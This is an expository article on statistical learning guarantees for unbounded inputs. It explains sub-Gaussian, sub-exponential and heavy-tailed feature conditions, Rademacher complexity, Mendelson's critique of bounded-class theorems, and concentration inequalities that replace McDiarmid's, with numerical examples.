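# Learning guarantees for unbounded features: sub-Gaussian and heavy-tailed inputs

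## Features, tails and what a learning guarantee says

In statistical learning theory, a learning guarantee (or generalisation bound) is a theorem that gives a limit on a trained model's error on new data, based on the sample size, the family of possible models and some assumptions about the source of the data. Very often one of these assumptions is that the model's numerical inputs, its features, never exceed a fixed size. Pixel brightness satisfies this assumption, but insurance claims and sensor readings with normal (Gaussian) noise have no fixed limit, or at least none known in advance. *Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer* (2026), which derives guarantees for the type of neural network behind current language models, starts with bounded inputs and then drops the assumption because real data often violate it. Theorems that don't assume a fixed limit usually impose a condition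 on how quickly large values become rare.

### The learning set-up

*Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019) describes the standard regression setting, which has a feature vector X with d numerical coordinates and a real-valued response Y. For example, X might contain the floor area and age of a house, and Y its price. The learner has n independent draws of the pair (X, Y) from an unknown distribution and fixes a class F of candidate predictors. F could be the class of linear predictors, f(x) = ⟨w, x⟩, which multiply each coordinate by a weight and add the products. A loss function measures how wrong each prediction is, and regression usually uses the squared loss, (f(X) − Y)².

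The risk of a predictor is its expected loss on a new pair,

R(f) = E (f(X) − Y)²,

and f* denotes the member of F with the smallest risk. The learner cannot compute R without knowing the distribution. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) therefore puts the sample average in its place and picks the predictor f̂ with the lowest average loss on the n pairs; ordinary least squares is ERM with the squared loss. The excess risk, R(f̂) − R(f*), is the price of having a sample instead of the distribution. Even f* makes errors, and their root mean square is the noise level σ. No amount of data brings the risk of a predictor in F below σ².

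Some theorems instead bound a distance, the mean of (f̂(X) − f*(X))². Mendelson (2014) works mostly with this distance in *Learning without Concentration*. For the squared loss and a convex class (one that contains every weighted average of its members), the excess risk is never smaller than this distance, so a bound on the excess risk also bounds the distance.

Since f̂ depends on the sample, its excess risk is itself random: an unlucky sample gives a bad predictor. A guarantee may limit the average of the excess risk over all possible samples. Or it may give a limit ε that holds with high probability,

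P( R(f̂) − R(f*) ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where δ is the failure probability, say 1%. These are different promises, and estimating a mean is enough to show it. Take n = 10,000 draws with variance 1 and use their average as the estimate. The mean squared error is 1/n whatever the distribution. If the draws are normal, the error stays below √(2 log(2/δ)/n) with probability 1 − δ, which comes to 0.033 for δ = 1% and 0.045 for δ = 0.01%. If a finite variance is all one knows, Chebyshev's inequality gives 1/√(nδ), or 0.1 and 1.0 for the same two values of δ. Lugosi and Mendelson note that for the sample average this is essentially the best possible, because some distributions nearly attain it. A hundredfold cut in the failure probability costs the normal sample about a third more error and the worst finite-variance sample ten times more, although the average error is identical. What separates the two cases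 is the chance of very large values.

### Tail classes

The tail of a random variable Z is the probability P(|Z| > t) as a function of t. Z is bounded if |Z| never exceeds some constant b, and its tail is then zero beyond b. A random sign, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, is a simple example.

A sub-Gaussian variable has a tail that falls at least as fast as that of a normal distribution. In the form that Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, give, this means

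P( |Z − E Z| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 exp(−t²/(2s²)) for all t > 0,

with a scale constant s that need not equal the standard deviation. The standard normal variable satisfies it with s = 1, and every bounded variable satisfies it with some s. Moments give an equivalent description. For a variable with mean zero, *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) derives from the tail bound that (E|Z|^k)^(1/k) is at most about 1.45 s√k for every whole number k ≥ 2. Conversely, moments that grow no faster than √k force a sub-Gaussian tail, as Vershynin's *Introduction to the non-asymptotic analysis of random matrices* (2010) proves.

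For a sub-exponential variable the exponent contains t instead of t²:

P( |Z| > t ) ≤ exp(1 − t/K) for all t ≥ 0,

and the moments may grow like k instead of √k. A waiting time with P(Z ≥ t) = exp(−t) is the model case. The square of a normal variable is another, and it is not sub-Gaussian.

"Heavy-tailed" has no single definition. Mendelson calls the term vague and offers polynomial decay as the typical case. Li and Liu (2024), in *Concentration and Moment Inequalities for General Functions of Independent Random Variables*, draw the line at the moment generating function, E exp(λZ). It is finite for λ near zero if Z is sub-Gaussian or sub-exponential, and it does not exist around zero for heavier tails. Their line puts the cube of a normal variable among the heavy-tailed ones even though all its moments are finite. Most theorems about heavy-tailed features concern something rougher, a tail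 of order

P( |Z| > t ) ≈ t^(−β),

where β is the tail index. Moments of order below β are then finite and those above it infinite. The Pareto variable with P(Z > t) = t⁻³ for t ≥ 1 has mean 1.5, variance 0.75 and an infinite third moment.

| Distribution | Chance of a draw above 5 | Chance of a draw above 10 | Level exceeded by one draw in a million | Level exceeded by one draw in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
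| Standard normal | 3 in 10 million | 8 in 10²⁴ | 4.8 | 6.0 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 0.7% | 0.005% | 13.8 | 20.7 |
| Pareto, tail index 3 | 0.8% | 0.1% | 100 | 1,000 |

Among a million draws, the largest standard normal value is about 5 and the largest Pareto value about 100, although the Pareto variable has the smaller variance. The exponential and Pareto tails are still almost indistinguishable at 5. The Pareto maximum is also much less predictable. It exceeds 200 in about one in eight samples of a million draws, while the chance that a million normal draws include a value above 10 is below 10⁻¹⁷. More data do not help, because the largest of n draws grows like n^(1/β) for a power tail, compared with only √(2 log n) for the normal distribution. A limit chosen to fit the first million Pareto draws will very likely be exceeded long before the billionth.

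A feature vector X is usually required to be sub-Gaussian in every direction, meaning that for every vector u of length 1, the projection ⟨u, X⟩ is sub-Gaussian with the same constant s. This suits linear prediction, where X matters only through ⟨w, X⟩. Independent coordinates with mean zero and a common sub-Gaussian constant are enough, by a lemma in Vershynin's *Introduction*. The same text gives an example where s grows with the dimension. There, X has length √d and points along one of the d coordinate axes, chosen at random. X is bounded, and therefore sub-Gaussian, and its mean square is 1 in every direction. But each coordinate is zero except for a rare jump to √d, so s has to grow at the order of √(d/log d), and a theorem whose bound contains s is of little use when d is large.

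A feature vector can be long even when its tails are light. A standard normal vector in d dimensions has mean squared length d, and by the chi-squared bound in Bandeira and colleagues, for 0 < t < 1 the squared length deviates from d by a fraction t or more with probability at most 2 exp(−dt²/8). With d = 10,000, the length lies between 94 and 105 in all but at most about eight samples in a million. These vectors are therefore about as long as the most extreme of a million Pareto draws, although their projection on any fixed direction is standard normal. An assumption that no feature vector is longer than r thus hides a dependence on d, even when the tails are light.

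### Features, response and loss

The features, the response or the loss can be unbounded, and theorems differ in which of these they allow. Mendelson gives separate examples for the first two. If Y = f*(X) + W with normal noise W, the response is unbounded even if the features are bounded. If X is a normal vector, every linear prediction with non-zero weights is unbounded, whatever the response. In a linear model, Y = ⟨w, X⟩ + W, unbounded features usually make the response unbounded too.

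The tails of the loss depend on both the features and the noise. With normal features and normal noise, the error f(X) − Y of a linear predictor is normal and its square is sub-exponential, which is the next heavier class. With power tails, squaring halves the tail index, so an error with index 3 has a squared loss with a finite mean and an infinite variance. Expanding the squared loss around f* also produces the product of f(X) − f*(X), which depends on the features, and f*(X) − Y, the noise. If both factors are sub-Gaussian, their product is in general only sub-exponential, and a lemma in *Generalized Score Matching for Non-Negative Data* (2018) gives this even when the factors are dependent.

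The choice of loss function can determine whether large features produce large losses. In classification, the loss that equals 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one is bounded for any features. The hinge loss max(0, 1 − Y f(X)), with labels Y = ±1, can become large because of the features alone, even though the labels are bounded. *Learning without Concentration for General Loss Functions* (2014) attributes ERM's trouble with outliers to the combination of heavy-tailed data and a fast-growing loss. An error of 100 gives a squared loss of 10,000 but an absolute loss of 100, so a single misleading point affects a least-squares fit far more. Other theorems put their condition directly on the loss. *A One-Sided McDiarmid-Type Inequality for Heavy Tails via Reverse KL Tensorization* (2026) requires only that the p-th moment of the loss, for some p between 1 and 2, have a common finite bound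 across the class, so it treats large losses the same way whether features or noise caused them. Applying such a theorem still requires working out what its condition implies for the features.

### Rademacher complexity, norm equivalence and the small-ball condition

The richer the class F, the likelier it is that some member fits the sample by luck. Rademacher complexity measures this by asking how well the class can correlate with coin flips. With independent random signs ε₁, …, εₙ,

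ℜₙ(F) = E sup over f in F of (1/n) Σᵢ εᵢ f(Xᵢ).

Bandeira and colleagues motivate the formula by randomly splitting the sample into two halves and comparing a predictor's average error on each; the signs record which half each point went to. The complexity is 0 for a class with a single member and 1 for a class that can produce every pattern of +1 and −1 on the sample. Applying the formula to the predictors' losses and doubling the result gives an upper bound on the average, over samples, of the largest amount by which any predictor's risk exceeds its empirical risk. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) states this bound and adds that the usual step to a high-probability bound needs a bounded loss.

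The complexity depends on the size of the features by definition. For linear predictors whose weight vector w has length at most B, the supremum is attained when w points along Σᵢ εᵢXᵢ, and the complexity equals (B/n) times the expected length of that sum. For standard normal features in d dimensions, this is about B√(d/n). Capping the loss does not change this number. *Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer* gives a similar reason for not relying on a truncated loss when inputs are unbounded.

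Two further conditions restrict the distribution without requiring light tails. Norm equivalence, in its L4–L2 form, compares two ways of measuring the size of a projection. There must be one constant L such that, for every direction u,

(E ⟨u, X⟩⁴)^(1/4) ≤ L (E ⟨u, X⟩²)^(1/2).

Standard normal features have L = 3^(1/4), about 1.32. Independent coordinates from Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, whose tail index is 5, have L of about 1.73, which is only slightly worse. The Pareto variable with index 3 has an infinite fourth moment, so no L works for it. It does satisfy Lugosi and Mendelson's weaker condition, which replaces the fourth moment with a moment of order q > 2, if q is below 3. Bounded features can also have a large L. For example, a feature that equals 1 with probability 1/10,000 and is otherwise 0 has L = 10.

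The small-ball condition is weaker again. In the version that *Risk minimization by median-of-means tournaments* (2016) records, there are positive constants κ and ρ such that, for all f and h in F (or equal to zero),

P( |f(X) − h(X)| ≥ κ ‖f − h‖ ) ≥ ρ, where ‖f − h‖² = E (f(X) − h(X))².

The small-ball condition requires two predictors that differ on average to differ noticeably on a fixed share of the data. It does not limit how large the difference can become on the remaining data. For linear predictors, norm equivalence implies the condition through the Paley–Zygmund inequality, which Mendelson uses for this purpose. With the L4–L2 form and κ = 1/2, the inequality gives ρ = 9/(16L⁴). That is 0.19 for normal features, where the true probability is 0.62, and 0.06 for the t-distributed ones. The survey by Lugosi and Mendelson uses the same name for a stricter requirement, under which the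 probability of a relatively small difference must fall below any chosen level once κ is small enough. This rules out differences that are exactly zero on a fixed share of the data.

Bounded predictors can violate the small-ball condition, as a short counterexample in *Fast Rates for General Unbounded Loss Functions* (2016) shows. Let X be a positive integer that takes the value j with probability pⱼ proportional to 1/j², and let the class consist of the zero function and the functions fⱼ that equal 1 at j and 0 elsewhere. All of these functions lie between 0 and 1, but fⱼ differs from zero only with probability pⱼ, which tends to zero as j grows, so no single ρ > 0 works for the whole class. *Learning bounded subsets of L_p* (2020) points out that proofs that use the small-ball condition to handle heavy-tailed classes can therefore fail for bounded ones.

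## Why proofs came to assume bounded features, and what that costs (1971 to 2005)

Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, proved the founding theorem of statistical learning theory without any condition on the inputs. Later authors introduced boundedness assumptions when they extended the proof from right-or-wrong classification to losses that can take any value.

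### Frequencies and probabilities

When a loss records only whether a label is right or wrong, a classifier's risk is the probability that it mislabels a new point, and its average loss on the sample is the relative frequency of mislabeled points. For any one classifier fixed in advance, the law of large numbers makes the frequency converge to the probability as the sample grows. But the classifier ERM produces depends on the sample, so frequency and probability have to be close for every classifier in the class at once. Vapnik and Chervonenkis first announced such a uniform law in a three-page note of 1968. Bottou (2013), in *In hindsight*, points out that the note already gives the construction of learning algorithms as the reason for wanting a uniform law.

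Their proof puts something observable in the place of the unknown probabilities. Imagine a second sample of n points next to the first. Suppose that the frequency of some event in the first sample is more than t away from its probability. If n is at least 2/t², then with a chance of at least one half the frequencies in the two samples differ by t/2 or more. The probability has now dropped out of the problem, and only 2n points matter. However many events the class contains, it can pick out only a limited number of different subsets of these points, at most m(2n), say. For any one subset, a random division of the 2n points into halves produces a difference of t/2 or more with probability at most 2 exp(−t²n/8). Adding this up over the subsets, and doubling because of the factor one half, gives

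P( some frequency is off by more than t ) ≤ 4 m(2n) exp(−t²n/8).

Vapnik and Chervonenkis also prove that m(r) either equals 2^r for every r or never exceeds r^k + 1 for some fixed k. The second case holds for half-spaces, the events used in linear classification. With two features and n = 10,000, half-planes pick out at most about 400 million subsets of the 2n = 20,000 points. The chance that any half-plane's observed frequency differs from its probability by more than 0.15 is then below 0.1%.

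This argument places no limits on the features because it uses only which side of the boundary each point is on, not its distance from the boundary. The theorem therefore holds equally for normally distributed features and for features with infinite variance.

### From events to losses

Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, carried the argument over to real-valued predictors. Write R̂(f) for the average loss of f on the sample. ERM makes R̂ as small as possible, so R̂(f̂) ≤ R̂(f*), and therefore

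R(f̂) − R(f*) ≤ [R(f̂) − R̂(f̂)] + [R̂(f*) − R(f*)].

The second bracket concerns a single predictor that does not depend on the sample. The first is at most

Z = sup over f in F of ( R(f) − R̂(f) ),

and most of the work goes into bounding Z.

Symmetrisation bounds its average. As in 1971, a second sample (Xᵢ′, Yᵢ′) stands in for the unknown distribution. R(f) is the mean of the average loss on this second sample, so E Z is no larger than the mean of the greatest difference between the two sample averages. Swapping the i-th points of the two samples leaves their joint distribution as it was, and one may therefore attach a random sign εᵢ to each difference. With ℓ_f(X, Y) for the loss of f, and ℓ∘F for the set of all these losses,

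E Z ≤ E sup over f of (1/n) Σᵢ εᵢ [ ℓ_f(Xᵢ′, Yᵢ′) − ℓ_f(Xᵢ, Yᵢ) ] ≤ 2 ℜₙ(ℓ∘F).

The proof requires finite averages and nothing more, so symmetrisation works for unbounded features.

The next step goes from the average of Z to a statement that holds with high probability. Bartlett and Mendelson use McDiarmid's inequality, also known as the bounded-difference inequality. If changing the i-th of n independent data points, and no other, can never change Z by more than cᵢ, then

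P( Z − E Z ≥ t ) ≤ exp( −2t² / Σᵢ cᵢ² ).

When all losses lie between 0 and b, a single data point changes Z by at most b/n. With probability at least 1 − δ, then,

Z ≤ E Z + b √( log(1/δ) / (2n) ).

For b = 1, n = 10,000 and δ = 1%, the added term is 0.015. The corresponding term in Bartlett and Mendelson's general theorem, for losses between 0 and 1, is about four times as large, because they first subtract from each loss its value at a prediction of zero and handle it separately.

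If the loss has no upper limit, one data point can move Z by any amount, so the constants cᵢ are infinite and the inequality gives no information. Maurer and Pontil (2021), in *Some Hoeffding- and Bernstein-type Concentration Inequalities*, note that this happens even when the tails are light enough that one would expect exponentially small failure probabilities. For light tails, then, the problem is a limitation of this particular inequality. For heavy tails, no better inequality could restore the dependence on log(1/δ) for errors in both directions, because the average of n draws assumed only to have finite variance can miss its mean by order 1/√(nδ), as the first section showed.

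Contraction connects the complexity of the losses with that of the predictors, which is usually easier to calculate. The inequality is due to Ledoux and Talagrand. If a change in the prediction never changes the loss by more than L times as much (the loss is then Lipschitz with constant L), then

ℜₙ(ℓ∘F) ≤ L ℜₙ(F).

Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson (2005) give it in this form in *Local Rademacher Complexities*. The 2002 paper has an extra factor of 2 because its definition of complexity takes an absolute value. The absolute loss and the hinge loss have L = 1 for any features. The squared loss has slope 2|f(X) − Y|, which grows with the error, so L is finite only if the errors are bounded. If predictions and responses lie between −1 and 1, the errors are at most 2 and L = 4.

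For a linear predictor with weights of length at most B, bounding the predictions requires bounding the length of X, which can weaken the guarantee considerably even when the tails are light. Suppose the features are standard normal in 10,000 dimensions, so that their length is almost always between 94 and 105, and Y is an exact linear function of them. If the true and fitted weights both have length at most 1, the root mean square error is at most 2. But if we know only that the features have length at most 105, errors as large as 210 are possible, and the contraction step has to use a Lipschitz constant of L = 420. L depends on the worst error the assumptions allow, which here is about a hundred times larger than a typical error.

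### The complexity of linear predictors

The complexity of the linear class itself can do without such a limit. Since a mean is never larger than the corresponding root mean square, the earlier formula for linear predictors gives

ℜₙ(F) = (B/n) E‖Σᵢ εᵢXᵢ‖ ≤ (B/n) √( E‖Σᵢ εᵢXᵢ‖² ) = B √( E‖X‖² / n ).

The last equality follows from expanding the squared length. The cross terms εᵢεⱼ⟨Xᵢ, Xⱼ⟩ with i ≠ j have mean zero because the signs are independent, which leaves n terms with mean E‖X‖².

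The bound depends on the features only through their second moment. Suppose there are ten independent features, each a Pareto variable of index 3 with a random sign. Each has mean square 3, so E‖X‖² = 30, and with B = 1 and n = 10,000 the complexity is at most 0.055. For ten standard normal features, the bound is 0.032. Rescaling the Pareto features to variance 1 makes the two bounds equal, even though the third absolute moment is infinite for the Pareto features and finite for the normal ones.

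Bartlett and Mendelson prove this for kernel methods, which make linear predictions from a transformed feature vector. The squared length of that vector is k(X, X) in their notation, and the bound in their lemma depends only on its mean. Yet their theorem on the error rate of kernel classifiers assumes that k(x, x) has a finite maximum. To get a bound that a user can compute, they replace the expected complexity with its value on the sample, and they justify this step by using McDiarmid's inequality again, which applies to bounded predictors.

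Someone who knows E‖X‖² can skip that exchange. Suppose that the labels are ±1 and that the loss equals 1 whenever Y f(X) ≤ 0, then falls in a straight line, and is 0 from Y f(X) = γ onwards. This loss never exceeds 1 and has L = 1/γ. Symmetrisation, contraction and McDiarmid's inequality all apply, and with probability at least 1 − δ every linear predictor in the class satisfies

P( Y f(X) ≤ 0 ) ≤ R̂(f) + (2B/γ) √( E‖X‖² / n ) + √( log(1/δ) / (2n) ).

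For the ten Pareto features, with B = γ = 1 and δ = 1%, the two added terms come to about 0.12. The same proof fails for regression with the squared loss, because both contraction and McDiarmid's inequality require bounded errors.

### Local complexity and Talagrand's inequality

Even for bounded losses, the 2002 argument gives a limited rate. Bartlett and colleagues observe that the complexity of a whole class cannot produce an error bound smaller than order 1/√n, although in some problems the error falls almost as fast as 1/n. The reason is that Z takes the worst case over all predictors, while ERM will probably choose one close to f*. Their remedy, which builds on earlier work by Koltchinskii and Panchenko and by Massart, is to measure only the part of the class near f*:

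ℜₙ(F; s) = E sup over f in F with ‖f − f*‖ ≤ s of | (1/n) Σᵢ εᵢ (f − f*)(Xᵢ) |.

This is the local Rademacher complexity at distance s. A rough calculation shows how it leads to an error bound through a fixed point. Suppose F is convex and ERM returns a predictor f̂ at distance s from f*. Under the squared loss, the excess risk of f̂ is at least s², but its average loss on the sample is no higher than that of f*. The difference in loss between f̂ and f* therefore has a sample average at least s² below its population mean. For predictors within distance s of f*, such a gap is typically at most a constant times ℜₙ(F; s). So s² can be at most of this order, and the largest s for which this is possible is the fixed point that bounds the error.

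If the d features of a linear predictor are uncorrelated with mean zero and variance 1, the distance between two predictors equals the distance between their weight vectors, and ℜₙ(F; s) is at most s√(d/n). Setting this bound equal to s² gives s² = d/n. With d = 10 and n = 10,000, this is 0.001, compared with 0.032 from the global complexity for weights of length at most 1 (constants set to one in both).

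McDiarmid's inequality is too coarse for this argument, since its term of order 1/√n would swamp everything gained. Bartlett and colleagues use Talagrand's inequality instead, in a version by Bousquet that takes the variance into account. Let Z be the largest gap between mean and sample average over a class of functions whose values lie in an interval of width b and whose variances are at most v. Then for every α > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ,

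Z ≤ (1 + α) E Z + √( 2v log(1/δ) / n ) + (1/3 + 1/α) b log(1/δ) / n.

The width b must still be finite, but it now appears only in a term of order 1/n. For b = 1, v = 0.0001, n = 10,000, δ = 1% and α = 1, the last two terms add up to 0.0009, compared with 0.015 from McDiarmid's inequality.

To profit from the small variance, the proof must show that predictors with little excess risk also have an excess loss with little variance. For the squared loss the excess loss factorises:

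(f(X) − Y)² − (f*(X) − Y)² = (f(X) − f*(X)) (f(X) + f*(X) − 2Y).

If no error exceeds 1, the second factor is at most 2 in absolute value. The mean square of the excess loss is then at most 4‖f − f*‖², which for a convex class is at most four times the excess risk. Without a limit on the errors, the second factor can be arbitrarily large and this derivation fails. Proofs of fast rates therefore use boundedness here as well as in contraction and concentration.

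The local complexity itself again needs only a second moment. For kernel predictors of norm at most 1, Bartlett and colleagues quote the bound

√( (2/n) Σⱼ min(s², λⱼ) )

for the complexity of those whose mean square is at most s². Here the λⱼ are eigenvalues that measure how the mean squared length E k(X, X) spreads over different directions. The result assumes that this mean is finite. Their error bound for kernel regression assumes in addition that k(x, x) never exceeds 1. It is of order 1/√n at worst and of order (log n)/n when the eigenvalues, computed on the sample, fall exponentially.

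By 2005 such assumptions were routine. Bartlett and colleagues call bounded responses typical in the theory of regression, and say that unbounded ones are usually cut off at a threshold, with a bound on the probability of exceeding it. How well this works depends on the tail. If one draw in a million exceeds the threshold, a sample of 10,000 draws will stay within it with probability 99%. That threshold is about 5 for a standard normal error and 100 for an error whose size follows the Pareto distribution with index 3. The squared loss can then reach 25 in the normal case and 10,000 in the Pareto case. McDiarmid's extra term is therefore about 0.4 for the normal error, whose mean square is 1, and about 150 for the Pareto error, whose mean square is 3.

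### The bounded-class theorem and its critic

Mendelson, a co-author of both the 2002 and the 2005 papers, later took the resulting theorem as the target of *Learning without Concentration*. In his formulation F is a closed convex class, and all predictors in F and the response Y are bounded by 1. Let s* be the smallest s for which ℜₙ(F; s) ≤ c₂s². Then for every t > 0, with probability at least 1 − c₀ exp(−t), ERM with the squared loss satisfies

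‖f̂ − f*‖² ≤ c₁ max( s*², t/n ),

where c₀, c₁ and c₂ are constants that depend on nothing else in the problem.

He first objects that the theorem covers neither normal features nor regression with normal noise, which he calls arguably the most basic statistical problem. More generally, linear predictors are bounded only if the features are bounded.

Mendelson also objects that the bound does not depend on the noise level σ. Neither s* nor t/n changes when the responses move closer to f*. If Y equals f*(X) exactly, the problem is much easier and the learner can sometimes recover f* without error, but the theorem gives the same bound as for a noisy response. This criticism applies even to data that satisfy every assumption of the theorem, and he supports it with an example whose features are extremely well behaved.

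### An example with bounded features

Let the d features be independent random signs, and let the class contain every linear predictor whose weights sum to at most B in absolute value. These weight vectors form the ℓ1 ball of radius B, which is also used in the LASSO, a regression method that favours weight vectors with few non-zero entries. The response is Y = ⟨w₀, X⟩ ± σ, where w₀ is in the ball, σ is at most B and the sign is random. Predictions are then at most B in absolute value, and responses are at most B + σ. Since the features are uncorrelated with variance 1, the squared error ‖f̂ − f*‖² equals the squared Euclidean distance between the estimated weights and w₀.

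With all constants set to one, the bounded-class theorem gives, for n ≤ d²,

(B²/√n) √( log(2d/√n) ).

The correct rate is the larger of two quantities. One reflects predictors that cannot be told apart on the sample even without noise. It is (B²/n) log(2d/n) for n ≤ d and zero for larger n. The other reflects the noise and equals

(Bσ/√n) √( log(2dσ/(B√n)) ) for n ≤ d²σ²/B², and σ²d/n for larger n.

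Both results concern the same procedure, least squares over the ℓ1 ball, so any difference between them comes from the analysis. Mendelson cites a matching lower bound showing that no procedure can improve on the order of the correct rate with confidence above 3/4.

Let n = 10,000, d = 1,000 and B = 1. The classical formula gives 0.01 × √(log 20), or about 0.017. For σ = 0.01, d²σ²/B² is 100, far below n, and the correct rate is σ²d/n = 0.00001. Other noise levels give the following values.

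| Noise level σ | Bounded-class theorem | Correct rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| 0.1 | 0.017 | 0.0008 |
| 0.01 | 0.017 | 0.00001 |
| 0 | 0.017 | 0 |

The classical bound and the correct rate agree when the noise is as large as the assumptions permit. In the last row, the learner has 10,000 exact linear equations for 1,000 unknown weights, and solving them recovers w₀. The classical bound also depends incorrectly on the radius B. If B rises to 10 while σ stays at 0.01, the bound grows a hundredfold to 1.7, but the correct rate remains 0.00001.

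The gap arises mostly in the contraction step. Written differently from before, the excess loss is

(f(X) − f*(X))² + 2 (f*(X) − Y) (f(X) − f*(X)).

The noise enters through the product on the right. Controlling it requires bounding sums of the form (1/n) Σᵢ εᵢ (f*(Xᵢ) − Yᵢ) (f − f*)(Xᵢ), where each term has the multiplier f*(Xᵢ) − Yᵢ. In the example, each multiplier is ±σ. Contraction replaces it with the largest error that the boundedness assumption allows, which is of order B, so σ drops out of the calculation. One factor B in the classical bound comes from this replacement and the other from the size of the ball. Mendelson gets the same B² by dividing all predictions and responses by B so that the theorem applies, then scaling the squared error back up.

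At the fixed point, s² equals the size of the multipliers times the local complexity. For the ℓ1 ball, the local complexity is roughly the smaller of s√(d/n), which is 0.32s here, and a limit of about 0.017 set by the ball's radius. With multipliers of size 1, the limit applies and s² = 0.017. With multipliers of size 0.01, the limit would give s² = 0.00017, a hundred times less. But then s = 0.013 and 0.32s is only 0.004, so the limit no longer applies. Solving s² = 0.01 × 0.32s instead gives s² = 0.00001. Smaller multipliers therefore reduce s² both directly and by confining the search to a neighbourhood where the class is less complex.

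Setting the constants to one makes the classical bound look tighter than it is. In the version by Bartlett and colleagues, the fixed point is multiplied by 705, a factor they attribute to a shortcut in the proof. This turns a value of 0.017 into about 12. The squared distance between two weight vectors in an ℓ1 ball of radius 1 is at most 4, so the guarantee would be vacuous at this sample size.

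Mendelson's charge about the noise level does not hold for every theorem on bounded losses. For losses between 0 and 1, Bartlett and colleagues also prove that the risk of ERM is at most

L* + c ( √(L* r*) + r* ),

where L* is the smallest risk in the class, c is a constant and r* is a fixed point for the complexity of the losses. When L* is small, so is the square-root term. For the squared loss L* is σ², so this bound does respond to the noise. In noisy problems, though, the excess risk it allows is of order √r*, and Bartlett and colleagues themselves see no significant gain over earlier results there.

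Mendelson concludes that the framework of contraction and two-sided concentration must be abandoned, and sees no realistic hope of extending the proof to unbounded classes without a new argument. His own argument keeps the multipliers and requires only a lower bound on the average of (f − f*)². His conclusion is well supported for the squared loss with heavy tails, where contraction and concentration both fail, but it is too broad for losses with a bounded slope. Contraction still works for those losses, and Maurer and Pontil extended the rest of the proof to sub-exponential data by replacing McDiarmid's inequality with one that allows unbounded differences.

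## Tail conditions in place of bounds (2003 to 2026)

McDiarmid's inequality requires a fixed limit on how far one data point can move the quantity of interest. Its successors require only that large moves be rare, and they differ in how rare the moves must be. Let g be a function of the n data points, such as the largest gap Z between risk and average loss. If we hold every point fixed except the k-th, draw that one at random, and subtract the mean from the resulting value of g, we get a random variable gₖ that measures the influence of the k-th point. Its distribution may depend on the points held fixed. McDiarmid's inequality applies if every gₖ is bounded.

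### Sub-Gaussian and sub-exponential influence

The first extensions covered sub-Gaussian data. Maurer and Pontil credit Meir and Zhang's *Generalization Error Bounds for Bayesian Mixture Algorithms* (2003) with a learning bound of this kind, under a sub-Gaussian condition that involves the supremum over the whole class of predictors. Kontorovich (2014), in *Concentration in unbounded metric spaces and algorithmic stability*, put the condition on the data points instead. Suppose that replacing zᵢ by zᵢ′ changes g by no more than a distance d(zᵢ, zᵢ′), which may be unbounded. Take the distance between two independent draws, give it a random sign, and let Δᵢ be the sub-Gaussian constant of the result. Then

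P( |g − E g| > t ) ≤ 2 exp( −t² / (2 Σᵢ Δᵢ²) ).

For the average of n standard normal draws, the distance is |zᵢ − zᵢ′|/n and Δᵢ² = 2/n². With n = 10,000 and δ = 1%, this gives a deviation of at most 0.046, compared with 0.033 from the normal tail bound. Extending the bound from averages to general functions therefore makes it only a little looser.

Maurer and Pontil went one tail class further. They measure tails by the growth of moments: the sub-exponential norm ‖W‖_ψ1 is the largest value of (E|W|^p)^(1/p)/p over all p ≥ 1, and the sub-Gaussian norm ‖W‖_ψ2 has √p in the denominator. Their sub-Gaussian inequality is

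P( g − E g > t ) ≤ exp( −t² / (87 V₂) ),

where V₂ is the largest value that Σₖ ‖gₖ‖²_ψ2 can take as the points held fixed vary. They describe it as the less novel of their results and note that Kontorovich's constants are better. In exchange, V₂ is the maximum of a sum, which can be smaller than the sum of the separate maxima.

For sub-exponential influence they found nothing comparable in earlier work. Define V₁ like V₂ but with the sub-exponential norm, and let K be the largest single norm ‖gₖ‖_ψ1. Then

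P( g − E g > t ) ≤ exp( −t² / (29.6 V₁ + 5.44 K t) ).

The tail looks Gaussian when t is small, because the first term of the denominator dominates, and becomes exponential when t is large, because the second term dominates.

The proof uses Chernoff's method, which bounds the probability that g − E g exceeds t by exp(−λt) times the moment generating function E exp(λ(g − E g)), for any λ > 0. Maurer and Pontil write the logarithm of this function as an integral of an entropy. The entropy of g is at most an average of the summed entropies of the gₖ, so they can treat one variable at a time. They bound each entropy by the moments of gₖ by expanding the exponential in powers of gₖ, and the series converges as long as λ is small compared with 1/K. Choosing the best such λ gives the inequality.

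A third inequality has smaller constants when the gₖ are usually tiny. It replaces V₁ with a sum of ordinary moments of order slightly above 2, but has a larger factor in front of Kt. For the average of 10,000 waiting times with mean 1, McDiarmid's inequality gives no information. The sub-exponential inequality limits the deviation to 0.087 with 99% probability, and the third inequality, using fourth moments, limits it to 0.054. The true limit is about 0.023.

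Put into the argument of 2002 in McDiarmid's place, the sub-exponential inequality gives a Rademacher bound. Assume that every loss in the class changes by at most L‖z − z′‖ when the data point moves from z to z′. This is a Lipschitz condition in the data, not only in the prediction. If n ≥ log(1/δ), then with probability at least 1 − δ every predictor satisfies

R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + 2 ℜₙ(ℓ∘F) + 43.5 L ‖ ‖z‖ ‖_ψ1 √( log(1/δ) / n ).

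Their worked case is linear regression with unbounded features and responses, weights of length at most B, and a loss with slope at most 1, such as the absolute loss. Risk and average loss then differ by at most

(8/√n) ( B ‖ ‖X‖ ‖_ψ1 + ‖Y‖_ψ1 ) ( 1 + 5.44 √log(1/δ) ).

The bound shrinks at the classical rate of 1/√n without requiring bounded features, but its constants are large. With ten standard normal features, true weights of length 1, normal noise of variance 1, B = 1, n = 10,000 and δ = 1%, the bound is 4.3. Predicting zero for every point gives an average absolute error of 1.1, so the guarantee is uninformative at this sample size. Reducing the bound to 0.1 would take about 18 million points. Symmetrisation alone contributes at most 0.09, so nearly all of the 4.3 comes from loose constants.

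The bound also contains the tail norm of the length of X, and Maurer and Pontil warn about this norm's dependence on the dimension. If we know only the norms of the individual coordinates, the general estimate adds them up. For 10,000 standard normal features this gives about 8,000, although the length is close to 100. They argue that the assumption is reasonable when X is a bounded signal plus noise whose length has a small norm.

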